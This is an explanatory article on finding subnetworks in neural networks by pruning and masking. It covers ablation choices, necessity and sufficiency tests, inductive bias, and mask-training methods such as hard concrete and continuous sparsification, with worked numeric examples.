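# Subnetworks in neural networks: finding them by pruning and masking, and using them to shape what a network learns

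## Subnetworks, masks and inductive biases

A subnetwork is the part of a neural network that remains when some of its parts are switched off and the rest are left unchanged. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that specifies which parts stay. Researchers look for subnetworks because a trained network is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers, and a small piece that performs a recognisable task on its own is easier to study than the whole. They can also put such a piece into a new network before training, which may change which of several possible solutions the new network learns. The study of subnetworks belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal computations. Many of its methods come from pruning, the older engineering practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller.

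### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The constant is called a "bias", but it is unrelated to inductive bias, which is a property of the whole learner. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable numbers.

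Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. For each word, it computes how much weight to give each earlier word and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small ordinary network that transforms the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that every layer's heads and MLP add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, this total is the original input plus everything the components have added so far. A head is therefore convenient to remove, because its direct contribution is one term in a sum.

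Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the target outputs. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w·x, and its only training example has input 3 and target output 6. The squared error is (3w − 6)². At w = 1 its slope is −18, so a step size of 0.05 moves w up to 1.9. The slope there is −1.8, so the next step moves w to 1.99. With further steps, w approaches 2.

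### Masks, complements and ablation

*Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks* (Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick, 2023) defines a subnetwork as the original network run with the weights θ ⊙ m, where θ is the list of trained weights, m is a mask with a 0 or a 1 for every weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight keeps its trained value if its mask entry is 1 and becomes zero if the entry is 0.

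Four weights are enough to see this at work. Let a network have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units, h₁ = w₁x₁ and h₂ = w₂x₂, and let its output be y = w₃h₁ + w₄h₂. Suppose training has arrived at θ = (2, 3, 1, 1). The network then computes y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and for the inputs 5 and 4 it returns 22. Now apply the mask m = (1, 0, 1, 0):

θ ⊙ m = (2, 0, 1, 0), so y = 2x₁.

For the same inputs, the subnetwork returns 10. Flipping every entry of the mask gives (0, 1, 0, 1) and the weights (0, 3, 0, 1), which compute y = 3x₂ and return 12. This second network is the complement, which is everything except the subnetwork. In larger networks, the mask usually doesn't cover every part, and the uncovered parts belong to both the subnetwork and the complement. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) masked only weights in *Break It Down*, so the subnetwork and complement had the same added constants. In the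 toy network, 10 and 12 add up to the full network's 22 because it contains no nonlinear function. In a real network, subtracting the subnetwork's output from the full network's doesn't give the complement's output, so an experimenter has to run both the subnetwork and the complement.

The sparsity of a mask is the share of its entries that are zero, here 50%. Of the sixteen possible masks over four weights, three leave y = 2x₁. One is the mask above, and the other two, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1), each keep an extra weight that has no effect on the output. Searches for masks normally penalize size to exclude such weights. Lepori and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which is that removing a subnetwork with superfluous weights does needless damage to the rest of the network. For example, the complement of (1, 1, 1, 0) keeps only w₄, so it returns 0 for every input and loses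 the x₂ term as well as the x₁ term.

Nobody can try every mask on a network of useful size, because each extra weight doubles the number of masks. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla worked on a digit recogniser with 2,578 parameters. That network is tiny by present standards, but the number of possible masks over it has 777 digits.

Ablation means removing part of a network, or replacing its output, to see what changes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablate one weight at a time. They run a language model over the same text twice, once intact and once with the weight set to zero, and compare the predictions at every position. Measuring a weight's size is no substitute for ablation. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* trained a small network on data in which the correct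 output always matched input A and correlated with inputs B and C at 0.6 and 0.2. The trained weights were larger for inputs with higher correlations (3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C). Yet removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing B or C barely changed it.

Replacing a unit's output with zero can remove more than the information the unit carries. If the output stays around 5 on every input, it acts as a constant for the next layer, and zeroing it removes that constant too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses mean ablation, which fixes a deleted part at its average value over the training text.

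Gao and colleagues also give a clear example of a circuit, a subnetwork described as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections that carry information between them. In a transformer whose training had forced most weights to zero, they found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produces two signals, one that marks the presence of a quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. In *NeuroSurgeon*, a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) use the word "circuit" more broadly, for any part of a model that performs a high-level function, whether or not anyone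 has drawn its graph.

### Sufficient and necessary

A dataset and a loss define the target task, which is the behaviour a mask should preserve. A subnetwork is sufficient if it performs the target task alone, and necessary if the network fails at the task without it. Suppose the task in the four-weight network is to return twice the first input. The subnetwork (1, 0, 1, 0) is sufficient because it does this, and necessary because its complement returns three times the second input instead.

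Part of a network can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. The weight w₁ is necessary because nothing else carries x₁ into the network, but it is not sufficient on its own, because without w₃ its signal never reaches the output. If both hidden units instead took in x₁, and the task were only to get the sign of x₁ right, one half of the network would return 2x₁ and the other 3x₁, so each half would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. An experimenter who found only the first half would have a working subnetwork but a wrong belief about what the network depends on. Trained networks do have redundancy of this general kind. Mozer and Smolensky noted with some surprise that they could often delete a hidden unit and still meet their performance criterion without further training.

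Gao and colleagues ran both tests on their circuits. The model still performed the task at the level they had set when they froze every node outside the circuit at its mean. Its performance collapsed when they ablated the circuit's few nodes and left the rest intact. *Break It Down*, by Lepori and colleagues, adds a second task. If a network has separated two abilities, the complement should fail at the target task but still manage the other one. If it fails at both, the ablation may simply have damaged the network as a whole.

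### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner has seen one example, in which the input 3 goes with the output 6. The rules "add three" and "double it" both fit this example, but for the input 4 the first gives 7 and the second gives 8. A learner that reliably answers 8 has a preference that the example did not supply, and this preference is its inductive bias. Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training data (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). The word implies no fault, since a learner without any such preference could not generalise at all. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) bases this point on the no-free-lunch theorem that no learning algorithm is best for every problem.

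Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, open with this puzzle and then test small networks on a version of it. The single training example turned a string of ten a's into a string of twenty b's. Given twelve a's, a network that had learned to add ten would write 22 b's, and one that had learned to double would write 24. They trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starts. A recurrent network, which processes its input one symbol after another, followed the adding rule perfectly in 95 runs. When the example had twenty a's and forty b's, the same design doubled in 94 runs. One-layer transformers and convolutional networks wrote the memorised output whatever the input. The preferred rule therefore depended on the network's design, and for the same design it could change with the length of the training example.

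If a learner outputs w·x + b, every pair of values for w and b with 3w + b = 6 fits a training example with input 3 and target 6. Any preference for one of these pairs must therefore come from something other than the example.

- Architecture: remove b and the learner can only double. In the same way a convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every place in an image, favours rules that treat an object alike wherever it appears.
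- Data: a second example, 5 with 10, rules out adding three. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks trained to name objects by their shape, with tests of whether they then extend new names by shape too, as toddlers do after similar lessons.
- Starting weights: gradient descent from w = 1, b = 2 ends at w = 1.3, b = 2.1 and answers 7.3, while from w = 1.5, b = 0 it ends at w = 1.95, b = 0.15 and answers 7.95. On a larger scale, the experiments in *Injecting structural hints* (2023) gave transformers a leaning towards recursive or crossing structures before they met any natural language, and both groups did much better on language than the controls.

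The training algorithm also contributes to the inductive bias, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists it alongside architecture and data. In the small learner, gradient descent moves w three times as far as b because the input is 3. Nobody chose this bias, and such unplanned biases are hard to predict in large networks.

### From shrinking networks to studying them

Pruning began as a way to fit networks to scarce data and slow machines. Le Cun and colleagues estimated how much the error would rise if they set a given weight to zero (half the square of the weight, times the curvature of the error with respect to that weight) and deleted the weights with the lowest estimates. They removed about 60% of their digit recogniser's parameters, and after retraining it performed almost as well as before. Hassibi and Stork (1992) refined the estimate in *Second order derivatives for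 network pruning*. They aimed to extract rules from networks as well as reduce hardware and storage needs. Mozer and Smolensky had earlier pursued both aims. They gave each unit a coefficient of 0 or 1, in effect a mask, and trimmed a network that sorted pictures of trains by seven features. Two simple rules, each using two of the features, fitted the pictures equally well. The trained network relied on nearly all seven features, but after trimming it had the features of one rule or the other in each of 100 runs, compared with the 9.5% expected from random deletion.

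Retraining after each cut is useful in engineering, but it obscures what the original network contained because it changes the surviving weights. Around 2020, soon after the lottery ticket hypothesis drew attention to sparse subnetworks that train well from their original starting weights, researchers began to freeze the weights and train only the mask. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) required the final mask to be strictly 0 or 1, since intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a function the network never had. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush compared mask training with the usual method of training a small extra network to detect grammatical properties inside a language model. Their masks scored higher on trained models and lower on random ones, as one would hope of a method meant to find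 abilities rather than create them.

Work with subnetworks now involves finding, evaluating and using them. To find one, researchers choose a target task, decide which parts of the network the mask may remove, and search. To evaluate it, they test whether it is sufficient and necessary for the task, and whether a random or untrained network would have yielded one just as good. Zhang and colleagues use a subnetwork by copying it from a trained donor into an otherwise untrained recipient. The recipient starts with one computation in place and tends to learn solutions that use it. The researchers hope that controlling such inductive biases could, for example, discourage a hiring model from sorting applicants by a protected characteristic that happens to fit its training data.

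## Deciding which behaviour to isolate and what to mask

Before training a mask, an experimenter chooses a target task, the kind of part the mask can remove, and what the network receives in place of a removed part. Each choice affects which subnetwork the search finds, and a poor choice can make a real subnetwork seem absent.

### The target task

The experimenter has to express the behaviour as inputs and desired outputs before the search can start. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method to looking for subroutines specified in advance.

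Their image puzzles show how to isolate one component of a task. Each puzzle has four images of two shapes. In three images, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule, and the network has to pick it out. To find out whether a trained network checks "inside" separately from "touching", the researchers trained a mask on altered puzzles. In these, three images showed one shape inside the other, whether or not they touched, and the fourth showed neither shape inside the other. Touching was therefore irrelevant to the answer.

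The original network had never seen puzzles like these, so the researchers built the test sets differently. Three images again satisfied both conditions, but the odd image failed only on "inside" in the first set and only on "touching" in the second. A subnetwork that checks "inside" should solve the first set and fail on the second.

In the sentence version of the experiment, one target was the grammatical number of the subject. A pretrained language model probably already separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and a rule that treated "the farmers are old" as the odd one out among singular sentences would work against that ability. The researchers therefore kept singular and plural datasets apart, so that every rule-breaking sentence in the full task was also ungrammatical. The subject was always the second word, so a subnetwork could succeed by reading that word without identifying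 the subject. The researchers accepted this because they were studying how the network organises its subroutines, but calling the subnetwork a "subject detector" would overstate the result.

A second design trains the mask on a subset of the original examples. Csordás and colleagues took a network that could both add and multiply, and trained one mask on additions and another on multiplications. Comparing the masks shows whether the network uses different weights for the two operations. They also trained masks on easy mathematics problems and tested the subnetworks on hard ones that follow the same rules. If a subnetwork fails on the hard problems, its mask has removed weights that the network needed only for those problems.

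A better way to find the weights that serve a single class is to train a mask on all the other classes. A mask trained only on photographs of airplanes could succeed by keeping a subnetwork that outputs "airplane" for every image. Csordás and colleagues instead trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so that the size penalty would remove weights used only for the tenth class. This could still be solved trivially by disconnecting the output unit for the missing class, so they fixed the output layer's mask to one trained on all ten classes. That restricted the search to the layers that detect visual features.

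They advise choosing a target for which removing the subnetwork, or its complement, should change accuracy on some test set. Accuracy is easier to interpret than the overlap between two masks, because nobody knows in advance how much overlap to expect. They also drew every target from the network's training data, so that the subnetwork never had to generalise to a new problem.

The loss can reward either correct answers or agreement with the full network. If it rewards correct answers, the masked network may outperform the full network it was meant to explain. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, masked networks that convert recorded speech into numerical representations. With a small trained classifier added, one of these networks, Wav2Vec 2.0, identified 55.3% of vowels in the test recordings. With only 3.1% of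 its weights and 0.6% of its connections left, it identified 85.6%. They suggest that mask training adds some capacity to adapt, much as further training of the weights would. The subnetwork may be useful, but because it does so much better than the full network, it can't straightforwardly explain how the full network does the task.

### Weights, neurons, heads or edges

Masking single weights can separate two computations that pass through the same unit but share no weights. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and that one task depends only on x₁ and another only on x₂. A mask over units has to keep h for both tasks, so they appear to share computation, whereas a mask over weights can keep only the 2 for one task and only the 3 for the other. Csordás and colleagues describe units as "wires" because the weights do the computing. Their example is a recurrent network whose gates,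 the units that control what it stores, receive the current input through one set of weights and the stored state through another.

The NeuroSurgeon toolkit by Lepori and colleagues can train masks over either weights or neurons, so the software need not decide the choice. But you can learn little from a sparse weight mask about which neurons matter. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, point out that a neuron stays active until the mask has removed all its incoming connections. They tested an earlier method, DiscoGP, which masks both weights and connections, on the small language model GPT-2. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". DiscoGP removed none of the neurons in the first layer of the model's MLPs and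 0.1% of those in the second.

Attention heads and MLPs are far fewer than neurons and easier to describe, but they may be too coarse. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared them with neurons on six tasks in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the importance of every part and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The heads and MLPs that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up 88.6% of a typical example's circuit, against 3.9% for neurons. Yet removing a task's own heads and MLPs lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for another task. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLPs are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, while neurons are too fine to characterise the task in general. They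 selected parts by importance scores, so training a mask instead might find a better compromise.

An edge mask removes connections between components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that ablating a head affects every later component that reads its output, whereas ablating an edge affects only one recipient. This precision takes more memory, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Wei and colleagues could not fit HuBERT, another speech network, on a 24-gigabyte graphics card once they added edge masks. They saved memory by cutting some of the connections that the full method keeps, but the version that used the least memory reduced HuBERT's accuracy on consonants from 79.4% to 8.3%.

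Haider and colleagues mask parts of several sizes at once. They give a mask entry to every attention block (all the heads of one layer), MLP, head and neuron, and train all the entries together with a separate size penalty for each level. If an MLP's entry ends at zero, this removes all its neurons too. Training can therefore remove whole blocks, as well as single heads and neurons within the blocks that remain. For GPT-2, which has 124.5 million weights, this adds only 55,465 trainable numbers.

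On indirect object identification, multi-granular pruning removed half the MLPs and 76.4% of the heads, leaving a subnetwork that was 95.8% accurate. Edge Pruning, which learns masks over connections, reached 95.2% but removed no MLPs and 43% of the heads. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Edge Pruning, because Haider and colleagues counted a component as removed only if it had lost all its connections. Edge Pruning also stayed closer to the full model's output probabilities (a divergence of 0.169, against 0.466). But multi-granular pruning needed far less time and memory, taking 350 seconds and about 6 gigabytes, while Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds and 33 gigabytes. Multi-granular pruning doesn't show which of the surviving parts exchange information, but an experimenter can run an edge search on them afterwards, when there are fewer connections to consider.

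### What replaces a removed part

Suppose a head outputs 4 for singular sentences and 6 for plural ones, and a later unit subtracts 3 and replaces any negative result with zero. In normal use this unit outputs 1 or 3. An experimenter who ablates the head during a plural sentence has several options:

- Zero: the later unit receives 0 − 3 and outputs 0, which it never does in normal use.
- The average: the head's output becomes 5 and the later unit outputs 2, which favours neither number.
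- The value on an altered input: the head's output comes from the singular version of the sentence, so the later unit outputs 1, as if the sentence were singular.

Zeroing a head's output tests whether the task depends on anything from the head, even a constant. Replacing the output with its average tests only whether the task depends on the part that varies with the input. Replacing it with the head's output on an altered input tests only whether the task depends on the part that differs between the two inputs.

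Miller and colleagues apply this to indirect object identification. They recommend zeroing activations if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides the next word is a name. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that decision, which isolates the choice between the two names. In their view, the task "cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so that the correct circuit is known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of preceding characters that are x's. One of its connections, or edges, carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. The circuit must include this edge if the other edges are zeroed, but not if their signals are replaced with those from another text, because the replacement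 carries the same position information. Earlier researchers had compared the results of three search methods with the circuit that is correct under zeroing, although the methods themselves used or approximated substitution, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues made all three work on edges and compared the results with the circuit that is correct under substitution, every method recovered it perfectly.

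Zeroing a part of a network can also do damage by passing a misleading value to later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this "spoofing" and distinguishes it from "deletion", the loss of what the part conveyed about the input. Later layers process a zero like any other value. If it conflicts with signals from the intact parts, those layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training and that they never learned to handle.

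To measure spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a part's output. No constant carries information about the current input, so any extra harm from zeroing must come from spoofing. The same is true of values taken from random other inputs, because their expected harm is an average over constants and can't be lower than the harm from the best constant. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero, 33.0% as much as the average output and 17.7% as much as a value from a random input. Most of a typical part's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from spoofing.

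Haider and colleagues worry that a mask trained with zeros or averages may select parts that compensate for the unusual signals, and so create a new solution. They give each part the output

m × (value on the original input) + (1 − m) × (value on the altered input),

where m is its mask entry. For "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", the altered sentence has 1901 in place of 1950. Removed parts then push the model towards a wrong answer, and the surviving parts have to carry the information that separates the two years. The altered sentence must match the original almost word for word, however, and Li and Janson note that broad behaviours may have no suitable counterpart. It also shares content with the original, so a "removed" part can still supply useful information.

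Researchers still have reasons to use zero. In preliminary trials for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, replacing heads with their averages barely distinguished two groups of heads, since performance fell from about 60 to about 50 for both. The study therefore used zeroing, and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. Weight masks normally use zero because a weight is the same number on every input, so replacing it with its average would change nothing.

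Repeating an experiment with a different replacement value for the masked parts is a useful check. Li and Subramani used zeros in their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found an apparent specialisation using values from other inputs, but it vanished with zeros, and in two models it reversed.

### Settings that can spoil the result

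Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each signal and divide by a stored standard deviation, usually before a learned rescaling. The stored values come from training, when every weight was present. Suppose a signal had mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in training, so normalisation gave it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a mask lowers the signal's mean to 4 and its standard deviation to 1, the same stored values give it mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5, and a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero passes on almost nothing.

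Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, show how such losses accumulate. If every layer keeps 90% of the variance it should have, only about 7% is left after 25 layers, and the network responds to all images in nearly the same way. When they removed 80% of the weights of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, its accuracy fell below 1%. Recomputing the stored statistics raised it to 68.2% without changing any trained weight, so an experimenter who skipped this step would have wrongly concluded that the subnetwork was useless.

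*EagleEye* (2020) recommended recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on some training data before comparing pruned networks. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) instead repairs pruned networks by rescaling the surviving weights. Rescaling is reasonable for compression, but the result is no longer a subnetwork of the original. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues avoided stored statistics by building their image networks with instance normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each image separately. They did this partly because batch statistics would have differed between their test sets.

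Dropout, which turns off random units during training, is another complication. Lepori and colleagues trained without it because it makes a network more robust to losing a subnetwork, so ablation might show little effect. Csordás and colleagues note that dropout also encourages redundant sets of weights, so repeated searches may return different masks. In their image networks, though, removing the weights exclusive to a class did more damage when the networks had been trained with dropout. Its effect on an ablation is therefore hard to predict, and experimenters who use a ready-made model can't choose whether it was trained with dropout.

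Besides the added constants, experimenters often leave a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, outside the mask. Csordás and colleagues did so to preserve what the network had learned about each word. At first their embeddings were so large that many sets of connections to the next layer would work equally well. No single connection had a high probability of staying, so the final cut-off deleted the entire layer. Reducing the embeddings to 16 numbers per word solved the problem. Wei and colleagues were concerned that their unmasked classifier, rather than the masked network, might account for their accuracy. When they replaced it with a fixed random one, accuracy on HuBERT's vowels fell only from 89.2% to 88%.

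Leaving whole layers unmasked can reverse a conclusion about which weights are necessary for a task. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to compute two separate sums, found a mask for the first, and removed the hidden-layer weights it selected. When the input and output layers kept only the weights chosen by a mask for the full task, a feedforward network's accuracy on the first sum fell to 7%. When those two layers were left unmasked, accuracy was around 90%.

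The layer at which masking starts matters for the same reason, since every earlier layer stays unmasked. Lepori and colleagues tried masking the whole network, starting at the third of four stages, and starting at the fourth. Among the settings whose subnetwork reached 90% accuracy on its own task, they kept the one whose complement best preserved the other subroutine while losing the target. They chose it using separate validation data, but this selection still favours settings in which the two subroutines can be separated. Their results are therefore better evidence that a network's subroutines can be separated than of how separate they are when the layers are chosen arbitrarily.

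## Learning the mask

A network with N maskable parts has 2^N possible masks. Fixing the subnetwork's size in advance still leaves too many to try, since there are more than 10^139 ways to keep 100 of 1,000 weights. Gradient descent can't search the masks directly either, because it works by making small changes and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1.

Researchers therefore settle for a good mask instead of the best one. Some methods score each part separately and remove the parts with the lowest scores. Others let mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during training and force them to 0 or 1 at the end.

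### Scoring parts and cutting the lowest

The most direct way to score a part of a network is to remove it and measure how much the output changes. ACDC, an automated search for circuits, tests connections one at a time and drops any whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, point out that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of connections. CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million connections, which makes the search prohibitively slow.

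Magnitude pruning takes much less compute, because it just removes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but this also means it produces the same mask for every target task, so it can't, for example, separate a network's addition from its multiplication. The NeuroSurgeon toolkit by Lepori and colleagues includes it only as a baseline.

Gradient scores do depend on the task. Removing a weight θⱼ changes it by −θⱼ. If L is the loss on the target task and its slope stays constant, the loss changes by about

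ΔL ≈ −θⱼ · ∂L/∂θⱼ.

The gradient calculation used in training gives this slope for every weight at once. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) shows that several popular scores have this form. SNIP scores each weight by |θⱼ · ∂L/∂θⱼ| and removes the weights with the lowest scores. GraSP replaces the loss with the size of the gradient, because it aims to leave a network that still trains well. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections, ranks them, and keeps however many of the top-ranked ones the experimenter chooses.

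Gradient scores can fail even on a single weight. In the one-weight network that has learned to turn 3 into 6, the loss (3w − 6)² and its slope are both zero at w = 2, so the weight's score is zero. Yet removing the weight raises the loss to 36. The older score of Le Cun and colleagues, half the squared weight times the curvature, gives ½ · 2² · 18 = 36, which is exactly right here. Arora and Teuscher had the same problem when they tried to score weights by how closely the pruned network's outputs matched the full network's. The match is perfect when nothing has been removed, so every slope is zero, and they had to add a little random noise to the mask before computing the scores.

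A score also rates each part as if all the others will stay. If two hidden units carry the same signal, removing either does no harm, so both score low, but removing both loses the signal. Arora and Teuscher tested SNIP and GraSP on an untrained image network, judging each by the quantity it is meant to optimise. Even by that measure, both methods rarely beat baselines such as removing the smallest weights, and they did especially badly when few weights remained.

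### Training a mask by gradient descent

To learn a mask, an experimenter freezes the network's weights, attaches one adjustable number to each, and computes the mask entry from that number. Gradient descent then changes only the attached numbers, so as to reduce

L(θ ⊙ m) + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N).

The first term is the loss of the masked network on the target task. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each weight the mask keeps in full.

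Let gⱼ be the slope of the loss with respect to the masked weight. If mask entry mⱼ rises slightly, the total changes at a rate of θⱼgⱼ + λ. For a weight of 2 with a slope of −0.3, raising the entry lowers the loss at a rate of 0.6, so gradient descent raises the entry if λ = 0.1 and lowers it if λ = 1. Gradient scores use the same product θⱼgⱼ, but training recomputes it after every step, while the other weights are partly masked, so it can respond to what the mask has already removed. In the example of the two redundant units, as one entry falls, the slope for the other grows in magnitude and keeps that entry from falling too.

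The methods below differ mainly in how they turn an adjustable number into a mask entry that ends up at 0 or 1. All of them use the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

### Hard concrete masks

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, make each mask entry random and train its odds. For each weight, the trained number is log α. At every training step the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

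s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / τ)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here z is the mask entry, and the temperature τ is fixed at 2/3. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it to between 0 and 1. Without the stretch, the entry could get close to 0 but never reach it, so every weight would still have some effect.

When log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives z = 0.5. A draw of 0.05 gives s = 0.012, which stretches to −0.086, so z is exactly 0. By symmetry, a draw of 0.95 gives exactly 1. Raising log α makes ones more common and zeros rarer. Each training step draws new noise, so a weight removed at one step can return at the next, and gradient descent can repeatedly compare the network with and without it.

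The penalty is the expected number of weights with non-zero mask entries. Louizos and colleagues derive a formula for it, so training doesn't have to estimate it from samples:

λ · Σ σ(log αⱼ − τ log(0.1/1.1)) ≈ λ · Σ σ(log αⱼ + 1.6).

A weight with log α = 0 contributes 0.83λ to the penalty, since it has an 83% chance of being at least partly present. At log α = −3, the contribution falls to 0.20λ. The penalty doesn't depend on the weight's size, so unlike penalties on magnitude, it doesn't shrink the weights that stay. One mask entry can also control all of a neuron's weights, in which case the penalty multiplies that entry's probability of being nonzero by the number of weights.

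Louizos and colleagues trained weights and masks together to produce smaller networks. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) applied the same distribution to frozen weights, following the probing method of Cao and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, then tested it on sentences that put familiar phrases in a new grammatical position. The full network translated 47.0% of one such set correctly. After training a mask for 300 passes through a set of similar sentences, they found a subnetwork that translated 91.4% correctly. The mask kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in each layer, so a learned mask needn't be very sparse.

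Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts hard concrete masks on connections. Like the method of Haider and colleagues, it mixes original and altered values in proportions set by the mask. Because each component reads a different mixture, the method needs extra memory to store the components' outputs separately instead of adding them all to the residual stream. Masks on connections alone also did not become very sparse, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each component its own mask entry and multiplied it by the entries of its outgoing connections. This let training remove many connections at once.

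### Gumbel-sigmoid masks

Csordás and colleagues wanted every weight to be either fully present or fully absent, even during training. Their trained number is l, and σ(l) is the probability of keeping the weight. At each step they draw two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and compute

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

b = 1 if s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The network runs with b, but a step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the gradient calculation treats b as if it were s. This is called a straight-through gradient.

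Suppose a weight of 3 has l = 2.2, which gives it a keep-probability of 0.9, the starting value Csordás and colleagues use for every weight. If a draw gives s = 0.7, then b = 1 and the weight acts as 3, not 2.1. But the gradient for l is computed as if the mask entry were 0.7. This gradient is generally wrong, because a tiny change in l would have left b at 1. Louizos and colleagues list this bias as a drawback, and Arora and Teuscher warn that it can leave some weights stuck. Csordás and colleagues reduce the random variation, though not the bias, by applying four to eight different masks to different parts of each batch.

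Their penalty is a constant times the sum of the l values, so it pushes every l down at the same rate, even when a weight's keep-probability is already near zero. The speech study by Wei and colleagues also uses Gumbel-sigmoid masks, but it penalizes the average of σ(l), so the push fades as a weight's probability approaches zero. Their loss has a further term that trains the complement to give nearly uniform predictions on the target task. This steers the search towards parts that are necessary for the task, rather than one of two redundant copies. It also means that when the complement later fails on those examples, it does so partly because training rewarded that failure.

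### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, avoid random draws altogether. Their mask entry is

m = σ(βs),

where s is the trained number and β is a single scale shared by all the weights. When β = 1 the mask is soft. As β grows, the sigmoid becomes steeper, until any positive s gives almost 1 and any negative s almost 0. At step t of T, β equals its final value raised to the power t/T, so it grows by a fixed percentage each time.

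Zhang and colleagues used this method to find the subnetworks they transplanted. They started every s at −0.1 and, in their arithmetic experiments, raised β from 1 to 100 over 50 epochs, or about 9.6% per epoch. The table shows one weight whose s stays at −0.1 and another whose s training has raised to +0.05.

| Epoch | β | Mask entry at s = −0.1 | Mask entry at s = +0.05 | β · m(1 − m) at s = −0.1 |
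|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.512 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 0.347 | 0.578 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 15.8 | 0.170 | 0.688 | 2.24 |
| 40 | 39.8 | 0.018 | 0.880 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.993 | 0.005 |

At the start the two entries differ by less than 0.04, but by the end one weight has been removed and the other keeps almost its full value. Every s starts below zero, so a weight is removed unless the task loss pushes its s up hard enough, and for long enough, to overcome the penalty and cross zero.

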